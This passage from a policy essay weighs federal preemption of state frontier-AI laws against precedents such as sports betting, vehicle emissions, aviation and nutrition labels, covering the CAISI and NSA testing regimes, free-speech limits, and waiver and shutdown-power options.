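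Its leadership has also been unstable. The White House removed one director in April after four days, and his successor resigned within months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that in early November the center still had no permanent leader. It also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and officials had recently asked it to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress its findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money.

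A June 2026 executive order gave part of this job to the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government networks. Under the order, a small group of security officials is building classified tests of models' hacking ability, and the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models." The government then asks developers for up to 30 days' access to those models before the developers first release them to trusted partners.

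The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it, so outsiders have no way to catch mistakes. It proposes that government-funded research centers do the assessments. The White House had not published its testing framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). KEYT reports that some officials want the NSA to take over testing, while others say only CAISI has the right staff and the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate the work.

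In June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to write the center into law with $20 million a year until 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment. The bill would protect the center from being quietly closed but would not require any company to cooperate.

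For now, the expertise argument is a better reason to build a federal regulator than to remove state laws. A defender of the comparison could also reply that Washington can use its testing capacity to support state laws, as it used the mail in 1890. CAISI could examine models while Illinois continued to require audits. But federal officials may be unable to share classified results with Illinois, so the state could not always act on them.

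### Free speech

Betting laws seldom raise free-speech problems, because courts treat a bet as conduct. The main exceptions concern advertising. In 1993 the Supreme Court let the government enforce a federal ban on lottery advertising against a North Carolina radio station, although most of its listeners lived in Virginia, which had a lottery. In 1999 the Court refused to let the government apply a ban on casino advertisements to stations in Louisiana, where casinos were legal.

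AI systems produce text, images and sound, so rules on their output can easily become rules on speech. California passed a law in 2024 against deceptive AI-altered election content. The creator of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued, and a federal judge blocked most of the law within weeks and struck it down in 2025. A state that restricts speech because of its content usually has to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary, and few laws pass that test.

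Disclosure rules are usually safer because courts apply a lenient standard when a state requires a business to publish factual, uncontroversial information about what it sells. But it isn't always clear which disclosures qualify. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled subjects such as hate speech, because this forced them to take positions on controversial questions. A developer could challenge SB 53's safety framework requirement on the same ground. California would answer that how a company protects its model weights from theft is a matter of fact, and that answer seems right for most of what SB 53 requires.

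Courts also have not settled whether a chatbot's words count as speech. In 2025, in an early ruling in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they do and let most of the case continue.

States have less room to experiment with AI than with betting, because a court may strike down an AI rule on free-speech grounds before anyone can measure its effects. But the First Amendment restricts Congress as much as the states, so a federal ban on election deepfakes would face the same challenge. The free-speech objection is therefore only a weak reason to give Washington control of AI regulation.

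### The price of locking in a rule

A bet on the winner of a football game was much the same product in 2018 as in 1992, when Congress froze sports betting with PASPA. A ten-year freeze on state AI laws passed in 2015 would have lasted until 2025, more than two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Because AI changes faster than sports betting, a bad federal rule on AI could do more harm than PASPA did.

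Federal policy on AI has also changed quickly. KQ2, a Missouri television station, reports that President Trump at first took a light approach to regulation. By mid-June the administration had used export controls against Anthropic, and around the same time it asked OpenAI to release its most advanced model only to government-approved partners. A statute written in January would have reflected a different policy from one written in July.

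Gambling still shows that federal laws can end up governing technologies and products they weren't written for, and that warning applies with more force to AI. Congress wrote the Wire Act for bookmakers with telephones, and federal officials disagreed for much of the 2000s and 2010s about whether it banned online lotteries. Whether a Super Bowl contract is a bet now depends on how a 2010 law defines a swap.

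AI also changes quickly, so fixed technical thresholds in state laws, such as 10²⁶ operations, could become a poor measure of danger. But states can correct such mistakes without waiting for Congress. New York rewrote the RAISE Act within months of its signing.

An expiry date on a federal override, like the one in the June 2026 draft, would help, but less than it appears to. Congress first banned internet access taxes for three years, then renewed the ban repeatedly before making it permanent.

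### What Congress did with other technologies

Fu and Phillips-Robins looked at how Congress divided power over earlier technologies. They found that Congress usually overrode the states to keep conflicting laws from fragmenting a national industry, to stop one state from setting policy for the rest, or to use federal expertise. The table compares four of their cases with the 1992 freeze on sports betting.

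| Subject | What led Congress to act | Federal rules | Power left to the states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air travel, 1958 and 1978 | Fatal crashes between military and civilian aircraft; later, a wish to loosen federal controls | A single system of flight rules, with lighter economic regulation from 1978 | None over rates, routes or services |
| Vehicle emissions, 1965 and 1967 | California's limits, then proposals in New York and Pennsylvania | National emissions standards | California alone could seek a waiver |
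| Nutrition labels, 1990 | A wave of state labelling bills | Detailed national labels | Enforcement of the national rules |
| Labels on genetically modified food, 2016 | Vermont's law and bills in about half the states | A much weaker national label | No labelling requirements of their own |
| Sports betting, 1992 | State plans for sports pools | None | Existing bans, plus older betting in four states |

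Congress supplied a federal rule in all four technology cases, though it does not always do so. Its ban on internet access taxes had no federal replacement, but that ban covered a single tax, while the House moratorium would have suspended most state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act is much closer to the usual pattern because it imposes federal duties of its own.

The nutrition-label case suggests how such a bill can pass. Food companies wanted Congress to stop states from setting their own labeling rules. George H. W. Bush's administration doubted the need for this, and state leaders feared weak federal rules and distant enforcement. The administration agreed to override state rules after legislators wrote tough federal ones and let the states enforce them. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that compromise is most likely when companies fear a growing number of state laws more than a single federal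 one, but before those state laws are entrenched. With three similar state laws on frontier AI in force or about to take effect, AI regulation may be near that point.

A single state's law can provoke Congress to override it. Vermont's labelling requirement for genetically modified food took effect in July 2016, and President Obama signed the federal replacement less than a month later. Fu and Phillips-Robins think Congress is justified in overriding a state's rule when the state is an outlier, the rule is seriously flawed, and the rule is likely to become a national standard. Vermont's law arguably met all three conditions. Experts broadly agreed that the food posed no extra risk, and Connecticut and Maine had passed similar laws that would take effect once enough other states joined them.

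Colorado's 2024 AI act met the first condition and arguably the second, but it did not spread, and Colorado replaced it without an order from Congress. Illinois's audit requirement is also unusual, but there is no expert consensus that audits are useless, and the FRONTIER Act would require them. Vermont is therefore a poor precedent for overriding the Illinois law.

Federal rules are not always lighter than state rules. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that critics accuse both the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of slowing innovation more than safety requires. A single federal AI regulator, which some AI companies want, could make every new model wait for approval.

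### Which precedent fits which rule

Vehicle emissions rules are the best match for rules on building AI models. A car company builds an engine for a national market and cannot change it each time the car crosses a state line, much as a developer trains one model for all its customers. California regulated emissions first, and carmakers called its smog a special case. They asked for national standards only when other states began to follow. Frontier AI laws have spread from California in a similar way.

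Congress's solution left carmakers with two standards. In 1977 Congress let other states adopt California's rules, but not write a third set. An AI law could similarly set national rules and keep one stricter state standard, which other states could copy but not change. Companies could follow two standards for reports and audits fairly easily. Two standards for training would work less well, because a second version of a frontier model costs far more than a second version of an exhaust system.

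A waiver also might not last. In 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked three of California's emissions waivers, and the state sued to restore them. If an AI waiver depended on federal approval, an unfriendly administration could take it away.

Aviation is a closer comparison than gambling for the narrower question of who may stop a dangerous model. Pilots cannot follow two sets of flight rules in the same airspace, and similarly, a developer could not obey one state's order to shut a model down and another's order to keep it running. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a House bill that would give the federal government this kind of shutdown power.

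Gambling remains the closer comparison for rules on using AI, because companies can apply such rules state by state, as sportsbooks do. For AI therapy, another reason is that Illinois already licenses human therapists. Notices to users are an exception, because there is little reason for them to differ between states. Utah requires a notice that a mental-health chatbot is not a person. Congress could require the same notice nationwide and let state attorneys general enforce it, as it did with nutrition labels.
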